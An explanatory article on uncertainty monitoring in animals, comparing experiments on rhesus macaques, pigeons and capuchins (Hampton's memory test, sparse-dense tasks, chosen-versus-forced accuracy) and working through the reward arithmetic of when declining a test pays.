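# Uncertainty Monitoring Across Species and Self-Knowledge Across Language Model Scale

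## Testing for uncertainty in animals and language models

Uncertainty monitoring means deciding what to do based on a signal of how likely one is to be right. A student does it when she skips an exam question and comes back to it later. On many accounts, a monkey does it when it declines a memory test after forgetting the item. Psychologists often treat the ability as a kind of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive states, but they disagree about whether it always qualifies. Some reserve the term for a capacity to represent one's own knowledge and beliefs, which probably requires language. Others also accept a "procedural" form, in which feelings of knowing or of uncertainty guide behaviour without any concept of knowledge (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*).

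Rhesus macaques decline test trials that they are likely to get wrong. Pigeons have not done so reliably, and after many attempts it is still unclear whether capuchin monkeys can. Researchers dispute whether pigeons and capuchins lack the capacity or were given unsuitable tests. A seemingly similar question has come up about language models, the programs trained to predict text that underlie chatbots. Larger and further-trained models are often better at judging which of their own answers are right, though some kinds of training harm this ability. Whether the two patterns are related depends first on what the tests measure, so we start with two experiments on macaques.

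### The sparse-dense task

Smith, Shields and colleagues (1997), in *The uncertain response in humans and animals*, gave people and two rhesus macaques the same visual task. On each trial, a box of lit pixels appeared on a screen, and the subject moved a cursor to a symbol for "dense" or a symbol for "sparse". "Dense" was correct for one fixed number of pixels and "sparse" for any lower number, so a box just below the fixed number was very hard to classify. The monkeys earned food for a correct answer and got a timeout, an enforced wait before the next trial, for an error. Subjects could also decline the trial by choosing a third symbol, the uncertainty response. For the monkeys, this removed the box and started an easier trial, where they could expect to earn food.

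Declining led to a detour that took time. A monkey that always declined would waste many trials it could have won outright, while one that never declined would sit through many timeouts. The best policy was to answer the easy boxes and decline the ones near the boundary.

In one version of the task, the difficulty stayed near each subject's threshold, the point at which sparse and dense become hard to tell apart. People and both monkeys selectively escaped the difficult trials in this version. Results varied more in a second version, which used a fixed set of densities. Some people showed the same pattern, but one seldom escaped and gained little from it, and the monkeys differed from each other in much the same way. Nobody would conclude that this person had no sense of uncertainty, and a low rate of escaping in a single monkey or pigeon is likewise weak evidence that the capacity is missing.

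A more serious difficulty with the monkeys' success is that the hard trials in this task also share a particular look. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, a 2009 review of the field, Robert Hampton, a psychologist at Emory University, argues that a macaque could learn from its history of rewards that boxes in a certain range of densities bring few rewards, and choose the third symbol whenever it sees one, without any access to its own state of mind. The usual remedy is a generalisation test, in which the experimenter switches to new stimuli. A subject that has learned a general rule about uncertainty should go on declining the hard trials at once, while one that has learned to avoid particular stimuli has to start again by trial and error.

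### Hampton's memory test

Hampton's own 2001 experiment dealt with the problem by making difficulty depend on memory. He trained macaques on delayed matching to sample, a test in which the subject sees an item, waits, and then picks it out from several. He gradually lengthened the delay until they scored above chance but below perfect. At that point they presumably remembered the sample on some trials and had forgotten it on others, and nothing on the screen showed which trials were which.

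He then added a choice at the end of the delay, before the test images appeared. A monkey could take the test and receive a favourite food if it answered correctly, or decline and receive a less attractive food for certain. On other trials it had to take the test.

The experiment is informative because the animal cannot decline some of the tests. Crystal (2019) reasons that an animal that can tell whether it has a memory will be more accurate if it may decline the tests for which it has forgotten the answer. The tests it accepts will be mostly ones it remembers, whereas the compulsory tests will be a mixture of remembered and forgotten ones. The chosen-forced advantage, which Crystal calls accuracy divergence, is accuracy on tests the subject chose to take minus accuracy on tests it could not decline. If the animal declines at random, or because it happens to want the other food just then,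 this difference should be about zero, however often it declines.

Hampton's macaques were more accurate on the tests they accepted. He also manipulated memory directly. On some trials he showed no sample, so there was nothing to remember, and the monkeys declined the vast majority of these tests. They also declined more often when he lengthened the delay. They saw new images every day, so it is very unlikely that they had learned to avoid certain pictures.

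The monkeys might instead recognise, perhaps from posture or general arousal, whether they are attentive, and accept tests when they are. This explanation remains possible but is weaker because they declined tests when no sample had appeared, so the sample itself would have to trigger the attentive state, which would make that state rather like a memory. Hampton concludes by elimination that the most likely explanation is introspection, the monkey's private access to the strength or presence of its own memory. His conclusion is tentative because his list of alternatives is not complete.

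These experiments provide two standards for uncertainty monitoring. On a perceptual task, a subject passes if it selectively declines the trials it finds hard. On a memory task, it passes if it decides whether to take the test before seeing it, and is then more accurate on the tests it accepts than on those it is forced to take. Researchers have applied both standards to pigeons and capuchins.

### Criteria, and the timing of the judgment

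Hampton's review gives four criteria that any laboratory test of metacognition has to meet:

1. There is a primary behaviour that an observer can score for accuracy or efficiency, such as picking the right image.
2. Performance on it varies. A subject that is always right gives the experimenter nothing to correlate with its declining.
3. There is a secondary behaviour, also observable, from which one can infer monitoring or control. Declining is the usual one.
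4. The experimenter checks whether the two go together, that is, whether the subject really did not know the answers to the questions it skipped.

The check is strongest when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, as Hampton did by leaving out the sample. None of the criteria refers to experience or awareness, so they can apply to a dolphin as well as to a student, and a subject can satisfy all four by quite different means. Hampton separates private mechanisms, which rely on access that only the subject has, from public ones, which rely on information available to any observer. A psychologist who predicts that she can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology is relying on her general record, and a friend could predict this about as well. To predict whether she can recall the title of a particular book, she has to try to retrieve it, which gives her an advantage over the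 friend.

What a test can show about mechanism depends largely on when the subject makes its judgment. Prospective judgments come before the test appears, concurrent ones while it is visible, and retrospective ones after the subject has answered. Escaping a sparse-dense trial is a concurrent judgment, and declining Hampton's memory test is a prospective one. A monkey judges retrospectively when it bets on an answer it has just given, before learning whether it was right. Some judgments can be hard to classify. In a 2008 study by Suda-King, subjects decided before the final test whether to decline it, but the test items were already visible, so Hampton doubts that the judgment counts as prospective.

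Response competition is a simple mechanism that can explain concurrent judgments, in which an animal faces the test and the decline option together and can make only one response. When the animal knows the answer, it is strongly drawn to that answer and responds quickly. When it doesn't, it is only weakly drawn to either answer and hesitates, which leaves time for it to choose the decline option instead. The animal will then decline more often on difficult trials, even though it has not assessed what it knows. Hampton compares this to a rat that knows where the food is in a maze. The rat goes straight to the food and so explores less along the way, but we need not suppose that it first checked whether it knew enough.

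Separating the two responses in time removes the competition between them, whichever comes first, but the prospective and retrospective designs have different weaknesses. In a retrospective design, the animal has already experienced how long it took to answer. Slow answers tend to be wrong, so it could bet low whenever it had been slow. A prospective design mostly rules this out, because the animal chooses before there is a test to hesitate over, but it does not rule out learned associations with particular stimuli. In Foote and Crystal's 2007 study of duration judgments, rats had to decide before the test but were never moved to new stimuli, so Hampton leaves open the possibility that they had learned which durations to avoid. His own experiment with macaques used both early choice and changed conditions, which is why it is such strong evidence.

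The timing of the decision may affect both how hard a test is and how much it proves. An animal that decides with the test in front of it can look at the options and react to its own hesitation, whereas an animal that must decide beforehand has little besides its memory. Success on a concurrent test therefore needs more cautious interpretation than success on a prospective one. Failure on a prospective test needs more caution than failure on a concurrent one, because a species that fails only when the test is hidden may have a limited form of the ability.

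### When declining pays

How often a subject ought to decline depends on the rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns a prize *r*, an error earns nothing, and declining earns a sure reward *s*. If the subject's chance of being right is *p*, taking the test is worth *pr* on average, and declining is worth *s*. It should decline when *pr* < *s*, or in other words when

*p* < *s*/*r*.

In *Uncertainty in pigeons*, Sole, Shettleworth and Bennett (2003) gave pigeons six food pellets for a correct answer, none for an error, and an intermediate number for declining. If the reward for declining were four pellets, a pigeon should decline whenever its chance of success was below 4/6, or about 67%. If it were three, the threshold would be 50%. In a task with two possible answers, a guess is already right half the time, so the pigeon could never gain by declining. Ignoring the option would then be sensible,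 and would not show whether the pigeon could tell hard trials from easy ones.

Penalties raise the break-even point. If an error is equivalent to losing *c*, for instance because it wastes time, taking the test is worth *pr* − (1 − *p*)*c*, and the subject should decline when *p* < (*s* + *c*)/(*r* + *c*). With six pellets for a correct answer, three for declining, and a timeout as bad as losing two pellets, the threshold rises from 50% to 5/8, or about 63%. A timeout can therefore make an uncertainty response useful where it would otherwise be pointless.

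These formulas depend on how much the animal values each reward, which the experimenter rarely knows exactly. Hampton's monkeys, for example, were choosing between two foods. A monkey that likes the lesser food nearly as much as the better one may decline often, while one that hardly cares for it may rarely decline. Psychologists call this general readiness or reluctance to decline a response bias. It is separate from the ability to tell hard trials from easy ones, but a raw count of uncertainty responses reflects both.

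### Calibration and discrimination

When an animal declines a test, researchers learn only that something led it to decline. People and language models can state their confidence as a number, such as "70% sure", which lets researchers measure both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. With good calibration, about 70% of answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from errors. A person or model can have either without the other.

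Two responders each answer ten questions and get six right. Responder A reports 60% confidence in every answer. Responder B reports 90% confidence in each correct answer and 70% in each wrong one.

| | Responder A | Responder B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Confidence when right | 60% | 90% |
| Confidence when wrong | 60% | 70% |
| Mean confidence | 60% | 82% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.34 |
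| Discrimination | none | perfect |

Expected calibration error is a common measure of miscalibration. To compute it, we group the answers by stated confidence, take the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers. A has a single group with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its error is zero. B's "90%" group was always right, a gap of 0.10 on 60% of the answers, and its "70%" group was always wrong, a gap of 0.70 on the other 40%. B's error is therefore 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.34. This is larger than the 0.22 difference between B's mean confidence and overall accuracy, because in that difference B's underconfidence on correct answers partly offsets its overconfidence on errors.

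To measure discrimination, one can pair every correct answer with every error and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, counting a tie as half. There are 24 pairs here. B orders all 24 correctly and scores 1. All of A's pairs are ties, so A scores 0.5, the same as chance. A is better calibrated than B, but A's confidence doesn't help decide which of the ten answers to trust.

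The chosen-forced advantage depends on discrimination. Suppose the sure reward is 80% of the prize and both responders follow the break-even rule. B declines the four questions marked "70%" and answers the other six correctly. B therefore scores 100% on chosen tests and 60% on compulsory tests, an advantage of 40 percentage points. A declines every question, so there are no chosen tests to score. If A instead declined some questions at random, the expected advantage would be zero.

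If the sure reward is lowered to half the prize, B answers all ten questions because its confidence is never below 50%. The advantage then disappears, although B's discrimination is still perfect, because "70%" is far too high for answers that are always wrong. An animal could avoid this problem without being calibrated, by learning from its rewards how weak a memory has to be before declining earns more reward than answering.

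Response bias also limits the advantage. Suppose a subject would get 60% of forced tests right and, when it may decline, declines only tests it would have failed. If it declines a fraction *d* of them, its accuracy on the rest is 0.6/(1 − *d*). Declining 40% of the time raises its accuracy to 100%, the full advantage of 40 points. Declining 10% of the time raises it to only 67%, an advantage of about seven points. With a hundred chosen and a hundred forced tests, seven points is also about the standard error of the difference, so an experimenter could easily miss the effect in an animal that was reluctant to decline.

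## Pigeons offered an escape from hard tests

Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth introduced the comparison between chosen and compulsory tests with pigeons in 1999, and the same comparison made Hampton's macaque experiment so informative. Other researchers adopted the pair's standard for metacognition, which Crystal and Foote describe in *Metacognition in animals* (2009). An animal should choose early whether to take a test, and it should do better on chosen tests than on compulsory ones. It should also decline more tests as they get harder, and its advantage on chosen tests should grow with difficulty.

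The advantage should grow on harder tests because there are more failures to avoid. If a pigeon remembers the sample on a fraction *m* of trials and otherwise guesses among three images, its accuracy on forced tests is *m* + (1 − *m*)/3. If it chooses only the tests it remembers, it gets them all right, so the chosen-forced advantage is ⅔(1 − *m*). For a pigeon that remembers 85% of samples after a short delay and 40% after a long one, the advantage grows from 10 to 40 percentage points.

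Most of the evidence on pigeons comes from four studies. Inman and Shettleworth, Sutton and Shettleworth (2008), and Adams and Santi (2011) used delayed matching to sample, while Sole and colleagues used the sparse-dense task. None of the studies gave food for an error.

| Study | Test | Correct answer | Escape | Break-even chance of success | Average gain from a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
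| Inman and Shettleworth | Match one of three images | 6 pellets | 3 pellets | 0.50 | 2 pellets |
| Sutton and Shettleworth | Match the sample | 12 pellets | 5 pellets | 0.42 | 4 pellets with three images |
| Adams and Santi | Report a 2- or 8-second light | 8 s of grain | 4 s of grain | 0.50 | 4 s of grain |
| Sole and colleagues | Sparse or dense | 6 pellets | An intermediate number | Depends on that number | 3 pellets |

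### Escaping before and during the test

In Inman and Shettleworth's task, a pigeon had to pick the sample out of three images. *Information Seeking in Animals* (Roberts, McMillan and colleagues, 2012) describes two versions. In one, an escape symbol appeared with the three images. In the other, the pigeon had to decide before the three images appeared whether to take the test, as Hampton's macaques later did.

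When the symbol appeared with the images, the birds often escaped after long delays, where they also made more errors. Iwasaki, Kuroshima and Fujita report in *Pigeons Show Metamemory by Requesting Reduced Working Memory Loads* (2019) that the birds did not use the symbol to avoid long-delay tests when it came first. Some of the birds did better on chosen tests with the images visible, but none was clearly more accurate on chosen tests when the choice came first. Roberts and colleagues note that the advantage with the images visible did not grow with the delay. Crystal takes the 1999 results as suggesting that pigeons may show signs of metacognition, but thinks Sutton and Shettleworth's later study raises doubts about this.

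Sutton and Shettleworth first checked that pigeons would take the odds into account. Given a choice between five pellets and some chance of twelve, the birds preferred the twelve when the chance was high and the five when it was low. The researchers then used the same amounts in the matching task, and the birds still did not escape the long-delay tests when they had to choose beforehand. So the pigeons would turn down a poor chance of twelve pellets when the experimenters set the odds, but not when a long delay made the odds poor.

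The birds' escape rate also depended on when the option appeared. When the choice came before the test images, they escaped only about 3% of the tests that followed the sample without a delay. In a further experiment, where the option appeared with the images, they escaped about 57% of the time. This was mostly a change in response bias. In another 2009 article titled *Metacognition in animals*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti point out that the pigeons escaped more as the delay grew but were no more accurate on the tests they took.

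### What a bird that has forgotten should do

In the 1999 task, a bird should escape whenever its chance of being right is below 3/6, or 0.50. With three images, a bird that has forgotten the sample is right one time in three, so guessing earns it two pellets on average, while escaping earns it three. In the 2008 task, the threshold is 5/12, or about 0.42, and with three images guessing earns four pellets on average, while escaping earns five. A bird at chance should therefore escape in both tasks, but guessing loses it only one pellet per trial on average.

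A bird could follow much of this policy without monitoring its memory. If its accuracy after the longest delays fell below the threshold, it could learn that tests after long delays bring little reward and escape all of them. It has already sat through the delay when it chooses, even if it can't yet see the images. A lack of metamemory alone therefore would not explain why a pigeon fails to escape when it must choose before seeing the images, because it could still use the length of the delay as a cue. In a 2012 study by Goto and Watanabe, large-billed crows escaped more tests after long delays even though they had to choose first, and Iwasaki and colleagues suspect that the crows were responding to the length of the delay.

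The thresholds are also based on the assumption that six pellets are worth twice as much to a pigeon as three. Jozefowiez and colleagues relax this assumption by replacing an amount of food *A* with a subjective value *A*<sup>*c*</sup>. If *c* is below 1, each extra pellet adds less value than the one before, and the animal avoids gambles. The threshold becomes (*s*/*r*)<sup>*c*</sup>, where *s* is the sure reward and *r* the prize. They estimated *c* at 0.46 for Foote and Crystal's rats, which earned six pellets for a correct answer and three for declining. That raises the rats' threshold from 0.50 to about 0.73. With the same *c*, a pigeon in the 2008 task should escape whenever its chance of success is below about 0.67. But if *c* were above roughly 1.25, guessing among three images would have a higher expected subjective value for a pigeon than taking the five pellets. In Sutton and Shettleworth's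 preliminary check, however, the birds did give up the gamble at low odds.

Both studies rewarded the birds for escaping. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, object that the reward can make the escape symbol attractive in itself, whatever the animal remembers. Jozefowiez and colleagues reply that even an animal with genuine metacognition would never choose an escape that brought less reward than guessing at random. Both points seem right, and they are a reason to rely on the chosen-forced advantage, which a generous reward cannot produce by itself.

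### Learning the length of the delay

Adams and Santi's pigeons eventually showed such an advantage. Each bird saw a sample light for two or eight seconds, then chose whether to take a test by pecking a vertical or a horizontal line. One line led to the test, in which the bird reported the duration by pecking red or green. The other led to four seconds of grain with no test. Ten pigeons began training, three did not reach the required accuracy, and between five and seven contributed to each of the later results.

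At first these pigeons did no better than those in the earlier studies. They escaped 55% of the tests they could decline, and were no more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on compulsory ones. They did not escape more often when the experimenters left out the sample, and a 10-second delay raised the group's escape rate only slightly. After at least fifty sessions of testing, when the delay returned to zero, the birds began to do better on chosen tests. In a later phase, their accuracy with no delay averaged 81% on chosen tests and 73% on compulsory ones. Roberts and colleagues also report that two of the birds escaped clearly more often after a 10-second delay than after none. This increase was never statistically reliable for the group, although Iwasaki and colleagues describe it as if it applied to the pigeons in general.

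The rewards may be part of the reason. After ten seconds the birds answered at chance, which with two colours meant they were right half the time, so a guess earned four seconds of grain on average, the same as escaping. A bird that could tell it had forgotten therefore had little reason to escape, except to avoid the extra eight-second wait after an error, or if it disliked gambling. The trials without a sample had the same weakness, because the experimenters rewarded half the answers on them. When the birds took these tests, they also pecked the colour for "short" almost 90% of the time. They may have treated the absence of a light as a very short light, in which case they were not uncertain.

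Iwasaki and colleagues think the birds could have learned to escape after long delays without monitoring their memory. A bird often gets nothing for taking a test after ten seconds but always gets some grain for escaping. Over many sessions, the long delay could become a signal to peck the escape line. This could explain why two birds escaped more after ten seconds. They would have had little to learn from, though, since escaping saved them some waiting but brought no more grain on average. Jozefowiez and colleagues offer a similar explanation for one of Hampton's two macaques, which declined more tests after long delays without becoming more accurate on the tests it took.

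Learning about the delay can also produce a chosen-forced advantage if the experimenter pools tests with different delays. For example, a bird might be right 85% of the time with no delay and 50% of the time after ten seconds. If half its forced tests have each delay, it gets 67.5% of them right. Using only elapsed time to decide when to escape, it might avoid half of the no-delay tests and 90% of the ten-second tests. Most of the tests it takes would then be easy ones, and it would get 79% of them right, almost 12 points more than on the forced tests.

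This rule gives no advantage among tests with the same delay, because they all come with the same cue. Adams and Santi's birds showed their eight-point advantage on tests with no delay, so learning about delay length cannot explain it. The gap between trials might also predict difficulty, but the advantage was similar whether the gap was six seconds or sixty.

Their accuracy advantage must therefore come from something that varied between trials with the same delay, possibly the strength of the memory. Crystal and Foote apply a simple model to tasks like this one. In the model, the sample leaves a memory trace that fades, while the tendency to escape stays constant because escaping always earns a reward. The animal makes whichever response is stronger at that moment, so it escapes when the trace is weak. The model predicts more escapes after long delays and better accuracy on chosen tests,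 although nothing in it represents what the animal knows. A pigeon that worked this way would still be monitoring uncertainty, but Crystal and Foote would not count that as metacognition.

Lapses of attention could have a similar effect. A pigeon inclined to escape before the sample appears might watch the light carelessly, then escape if it can choose and do badly if it has to take the test. The birds initially scored between 80% and 90% on both kinds of test, so the later difference seems to come from worse performance on compulsory tests rather than better performance on chosen ones. *Animal metacognition?* (2003) points out that the interpretation of escape behaviour depends on how experimenters mix the two kinds of test. Adams and Santi mixed them within each session, which guards against slow changes in hunger or alertness but not against lapses on single trials.

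Inman and Shettleworth's standard requires the advantage to grow with the delay, and it did not. But this is weak evidence against the birds, because after ten seconds they had apparently forgotten every sample and were guessing even on the tests they chose to take. An intermediate delay, after which the birds remembered some samples but not others, would have been a fairer test.

### Ambiguous displays

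Pigeons escaped more selectively when the difficulty was visible on the screen. Sole and colleagues found that the birds pecked the uncertain option most often on displays that were hard to classify as sparse or dense, as people and macaques do. In other respects, the pigeons did not behave like macaques in comparable experiments. Jozefowiez and colleagues identify accuracy as one difference. Of the species tested on such tasks by 2009, only pigeons did not classify more accurately when they could decline.

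Sole and colleagues explain their result with a signal detection model in which the bird maximises the reward it perceives. Each display gives the bird an impression of density, which varies slightly even when the display is the same. The bird has learned how much food each response tends to bring for a given impression, and it pecks the option it expects to yield the most. Suppose that a correct answer yields six pellets and the uncertain option yields four. If an impression comes from a dense display nine times in ten, pecking "dense" yields 5.4 pellets on average, so the bird pecks "dense". Near the boundary, each answer is right less than two-thirds of the time and yields fewer than four pellets on average, so the bird pecks "uncertain". The uncertain option then works as a third category for middling displays, and the bird needs to know only what the display looks like and how much food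 each response has brought.

The model accounts for where the pigeons used the uncertain option, but not for their lack of an accuracy gain. In a simple example, two displays are equally common, one half a unit above the boundary and the other half a unit below, and a bird's impressions vary around the true value with a standard deviation of one unit. A bird that follows the model gets 69% right when it has to classify every display. When it can decline for four pellets, it declines 46% and gets 78% of the rest right. Its accuracy rises because it declines when its impression is near the boundary, where it is most often wrong. If pigeons gain nothing, their choice to decline may depend on something other than the impression that guides their answer. Alternatively, they may have had a smaller gain that was too hard to detect.

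### Timing and visible cues

Pigeons have used an escape option most readily when it appeared alongside the problem and an external cue, such as a medium density or a long delay, marked the hard trials. In Inman and Shettleworth's experiments, the timing of the escape option made a large difference. The delay alone cannot explain this, because the birds had experienced it whether the option appeared with the test images or before them. Response competition may explain the difference, since it could help the birds escape only once they could see the images.

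Adams and Santi's pigeons had to choose in advance and still became more accurate on chosen tests, so timing is not the whole explanation. Iwasaki and colleagues suspect that matching tasks load pigeons' working memory too heavily to show what the birds can monitor. A simpler improvement would be to use four colours instead of two in Adams and Santi's task. A guess would then earn two seconds of grain on average, half as much as escaping, so a bird would have a good reason to escape whenever it had forgotten. If every test also followed the same moderate delay, the bird could no longer use elapsed time to find the hard ones.

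## Capuchins and macaques offered the same uncertainty response

Sole and colleagues' pigeons earned food for pecking the uncertain option, so they could have used it as a label for displays of medium density. Experiments with capuchins test whether this kind of learning is enough to produce uncertainty responses. Capuchins are small South American monkeys that match or outperform macaques on many tasks that depend on learned associations. If declining a hard trial only required learning a third response to medium-density displays, capuchins should be good at it.

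### A middle response and an uncertainty response

Beran, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *The Psychological Organization of "Uncertainty" Responses and "Middle" Responses*, gave six capuchins two versions of the sparse-dense task. In both, a correct answer earned food and an error brought a timeout. In one version, the third response meant "middle" and earned food when the density was intermediate. In the other, it was an uncertainty response, which started the next trial without food or a timeout. Each monkey alternated between the versions and made the third response with the same joystick movement in both.

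The capuchins used the middle response easily and accurately but hardly used the uncertainty response, even though the displays near the boundary were the same.

The researchers then lengthened the timeout for errors to 90 seconds, more than four times its previous length. A correct trial took about three seconds, so each error took up the time of some thirty trials. They also removed the easiest displays, in case the monkeys had been earning enough on those to ignore their losses on the rest. Five of the six monkeys still rarely declined trials. The sixth began to decline hard ones, but perhaps only because switching between the versions had taught him that the two responses were interchangeable, in which case he was still labelling middling displays.

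These results count against treating the uncertainty response as a third category. The capuchins could learn to use a middle response for middling displays, yet they did not use the uncertainty response that way. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *The Curious Incident of the Capuchins*, use the same contrast against several other simple explanations. One is response competition, in which the pull towards "sparse" and "dense" weakens near the boundary and lets the third response win. That pull should weaken equally in both versions of the task, and so produce as many uncertainty responses as middle responses. Crystal and Foote had suggested that the monkeys carried a habit of moving the joystick downwards from one version to the other, but this habit would also have made the two patterns alike. Nor were the capuchins simply earning food as fast as they could, because in the second experiment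 they stood to gain more from the uncertainty response than from the middle response.

Smith and colleagues conclude that "middle" describes a display, as "sparse" and "dense" do, whereas an uncertainty response depends on the animal noticing that it cannot decide between sparse and dense. On this view, the capuchins lacked a signal that they were undecided or made little use of it.

The two versions also differed in that a correct middle response earned a pellet, while an uncertainty response never did. An animal that learns readily from food but gives little weight to timeouts would learn to use the middle response and ignore the uncertainty response, however well it monitored its uncertainty. Smith and colleagues object that a mathematical model that fitted both versions by using very different settings for each would not explain why the monkeys behaved so differently. But a single setting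 may be enough. Suppose a timeout seems half as bad to a capuchin as a pellet seems good. When the capuchin cannot classify a display, guessing between sparse and dense is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 pellets on average and declining is worth nothing, so it guesses. The same capuchin would choose "middle" when that earns a whole pellet.

The contrast therefore rules out the explanation that the animals were maximising their food over time, but not that they were learning mainly from the food they got straight after a response. Sole and colleagues' pigeons could have been learning this way, because their uncertain option earned food. That made the pigeons' option more like the capuchins' middle response than their uncertainty response.

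### What macaques do without a reward for declining

Macaques have declined hard trials under equally unrewarding conditions. In 2006, Beran and colleagues had two macaques judge whether an array contained more or fewer dots than a central number, which never appeared. Declining brought up the next trial, chosen at random, without food, a hint or a guaranteed easy trial. The macaques still declined most often when the number of dots was close to the central one.

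Another experiment from 2006 separated how difficult a macaque found a trial from its history of rewards. Smith and colleagues delayed the feedback in a sparse-dense task, so the monkeys did not learn after each trial whether they had been right. Displays in the lower 13 of 26 density ranges counted as sparse, but one monkey switched from answering "sparse" to answering "dense" at about the ninth. It therefore tended to be wrong just above its dividing line and right just below it. If it had been avoiding unrewarding displays, it would have declined trials mostly above the line. Instead, it declined about equally often on both sides, and less often the further a display was from the line. The monkey seems to have responded to its own indecision rather than to past rewards, though this result comes from a single animal.

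Smith and colleagues also cite a 2006 study by Washburn and others in which macaques declined the first trial of a new discrimination task, when they could not yet know what to do. They stopped declining on the second trial, once they had grasped the task. Conditioned responses rarely change after a single trial.

Researchers disagree about how macaques do this. In a comment published alongside the capuchin argument, Hampton (2009) suggests that such phenomena are best defined by their function because various mechanisms underlie them. If so, capuchins could lack one mechanism that macaques use but have others, which might appear only in a different kind of test.

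### Replacing food with delays

Low sensitivity to timeouts could explain the 2009 results even if capuchins and macaques do not differ in uncertainty monitoring. Perdue, Church and colleagues tested this possibility in *Exploring Potential Mechanisms Underlying the Lack of Uncertainty Monitoring in Capuchin Monkeys* (2015) by removing food from the density task. After every density trial, the monkey did an easy matching task, picking the copy of a picture that stayed on the screen. The monkeys could earn food only in the matching task, where they were right 90–100% of the time.

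The result of the density trial determined how long the monkeys waited for the matching task. The task appeared immediately after a correct answer, 6 seconds after an uncertainty response, and 30 seconds after an error. All three now had the same kind of consequence, and a monkey that gave the uncertainty response no longer gave up a chance of food.

A monkey with a chance *p* of being right waits (1 − *p*) × 30 seconds on average if it answers. Declining means a 6-second wait, so it should decline when *p* is below 80%. When it can only guess, declining cuts its average wait from 15 seconds to 6.

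Ten capuchins took part, five of them from the 2009 study. Three did not learn the density task. The other seven classified the displays well although they never earned food directly for doing so, which shows that long delays could teach them which answers to give. But they did not learn when to decline, since some hardly used the uncertainty response and others used it with no clear relation to difficulty.

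The displays may have been too easy for the capuchins to benefit from declining. In a second experiment, the researchers halved the difference between neighbouring densities, from 3.6% to 1.8% more pixels at each step. Among the five monkeys that learned the task in both experiments, accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. With an average of 81%, a monkey would have much less than an 80% chance of being right on many trials near the boundary, so declining those trials should have helped. Again, the capuchins did not decline more often on the hard displays.

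Previous experience doesn't explain this either. The monkeys already tested in 2009 might have learned to ignore the uncertainty response, but two monkeys that had never seen the density task learned to classify the displays and did not use the response selectively.

This is a serious problem for the idea that capuchins give timeouts too little weight. A monkey that cares half as much about every delay should still prefer 6 seconds to an average of 15. It would prefer to guess only if a 30-second wait seemed less than twice as bad as a 6-second one, perhaps because the chance of continuing immediately appealed to it so much. Perdue and colleagues note that in other experiments these same capuchins discounted delayed rewards about as much as macaques do, so an unusual attitude to waiting is unlikely to explain the difference between the species.

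The study had no macaque group, however, so we do not know whether macaques would have declined in this version. The uncertainty response also now carried a definite wait, so Perdue and colleagues compared it to a plea bargain. They conclude only that they have ruled out one explanation that does not involve metacognition.

### Six options instead of two

In all these density tasks, a capuchin guessing at random would be right half the time. Beran, Perdue and Smith (2014), in *What are my chances?*, made guessing less attractive by having capuchins and macaques search for the largest of six stimuli, so a random guess was right only one time in six. Difficulty varied across trials, and the monkeys could decline any of them.

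Every macaque, including some that had never used an uncertainty response before, selectively avoided the hardest trials. Most capuchins also declined some trials, though less often than the macaques. Beran, Perdue and Smith take this to mean that capuchins experience uncertainty and can respond to it, but less proficiently than macaques.

Finding the largest of six items differs from judging density in more ways than the chance of guessing correctly. In 2016, Beran and colleagues therefore alternated between two and six options in a single experiment with the same capuchins. The animals used the uncertainty response more often with six options, when a guess was less likely to succeed.

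An example with invented timings shows why the number of options matters. Suppose a monkey earns one pellet every 10 seconds on average. A 4-second timeout then costs it the time in which it would have earned 0.4 pellets. With two options, a guess earns half a pellet on average and risks the timeout half the time, so its value is

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 pellets.

With six options, a guess earns a pellet one time in six and leads to a timeout the other five times. It is worth about 0.17 − 0.33 = −0.17 pellets. Declining takes almost no time and is worth about zero, so the monkey should guess with two options and decline with six.

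With a 20-second timeout, each error costs two pellets' worth of time, and guessing no longer pays even with two options.

| Timeout | Value of a guess with two options | Value of a guess with six options |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.3 pellets | −0.17 pellets |
| 20 seconds | −0.5 pellets | −1.5 pellets |

At this rate of earning, the break-even timeout is 10 seconds with two options and 2 seconds with six. A capuchin that guesses with two options and declines with six may be weighing its chances sensibly if the timeout is between 2 and 10 seconds.

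### Could the capuchins of 2009 have been right to guess?

Beran, Perdue and Smith suggest that capuchins may be less averse to risk than macaques, rather than less sensitive to uncertainty. If so, the capuchins in the 2009 experiments may have ignored the uncertainty response because a 50% chance of food was good enough. But the timeouts in those experiments were long, roughly 20 seconds at first and 90 seconds later.

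How much food a monkey loses to these timeouts depends on how fast it was earning food. Suppose a capuchin reliably gets 60% of displays right and can only guess at the other 40%. Each trial takes it about three seconds, whether it answers or declines. If it always answers, it earns eight pellets and makes two errors in ten trials, on average.

| Timeout | Always answers | Declines the displays it would have to guess |
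|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 8 pellets in 70 seconds, or one every 9 seconds | 6 pellets in 30 seconds, or one every 5 seconds |
| 90 seconds | 8 pellets in 210 seconds, or one every 26 seconds | 6 pellets in 30 seconds, or one every 5 seconds |

By declining, this monkey would earn 75% faster with the 20-second timeout and more than five times as fast with the 90-second one. The proportion of hard displays has little effect on whether declining helps. With three-second trials, a monkey that always answers would gain by declining its pure guesses as long as its overall accuracy is above about 58% with the 20-second timeout, or about 52% with the 90-second one.

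So a moderate tolerance of risk cannot explain the capuchins' behaviour in 2009. An animal with ordinary risk tolerance accepts an uncertain reward that is worth about as much on average as a safe one, but these capuchins took gambles that lost them a great deal of food. A monkey will prefer a guess between two options only if it dislikes a timeout less than it likes one pellet. The monkey in the example, which always answers and faces 90-second timeouts, could earn about 3.4 pellets in the time each timeout takes. To prefer guessing, it would have to ignore more than two-thirds of that loss.

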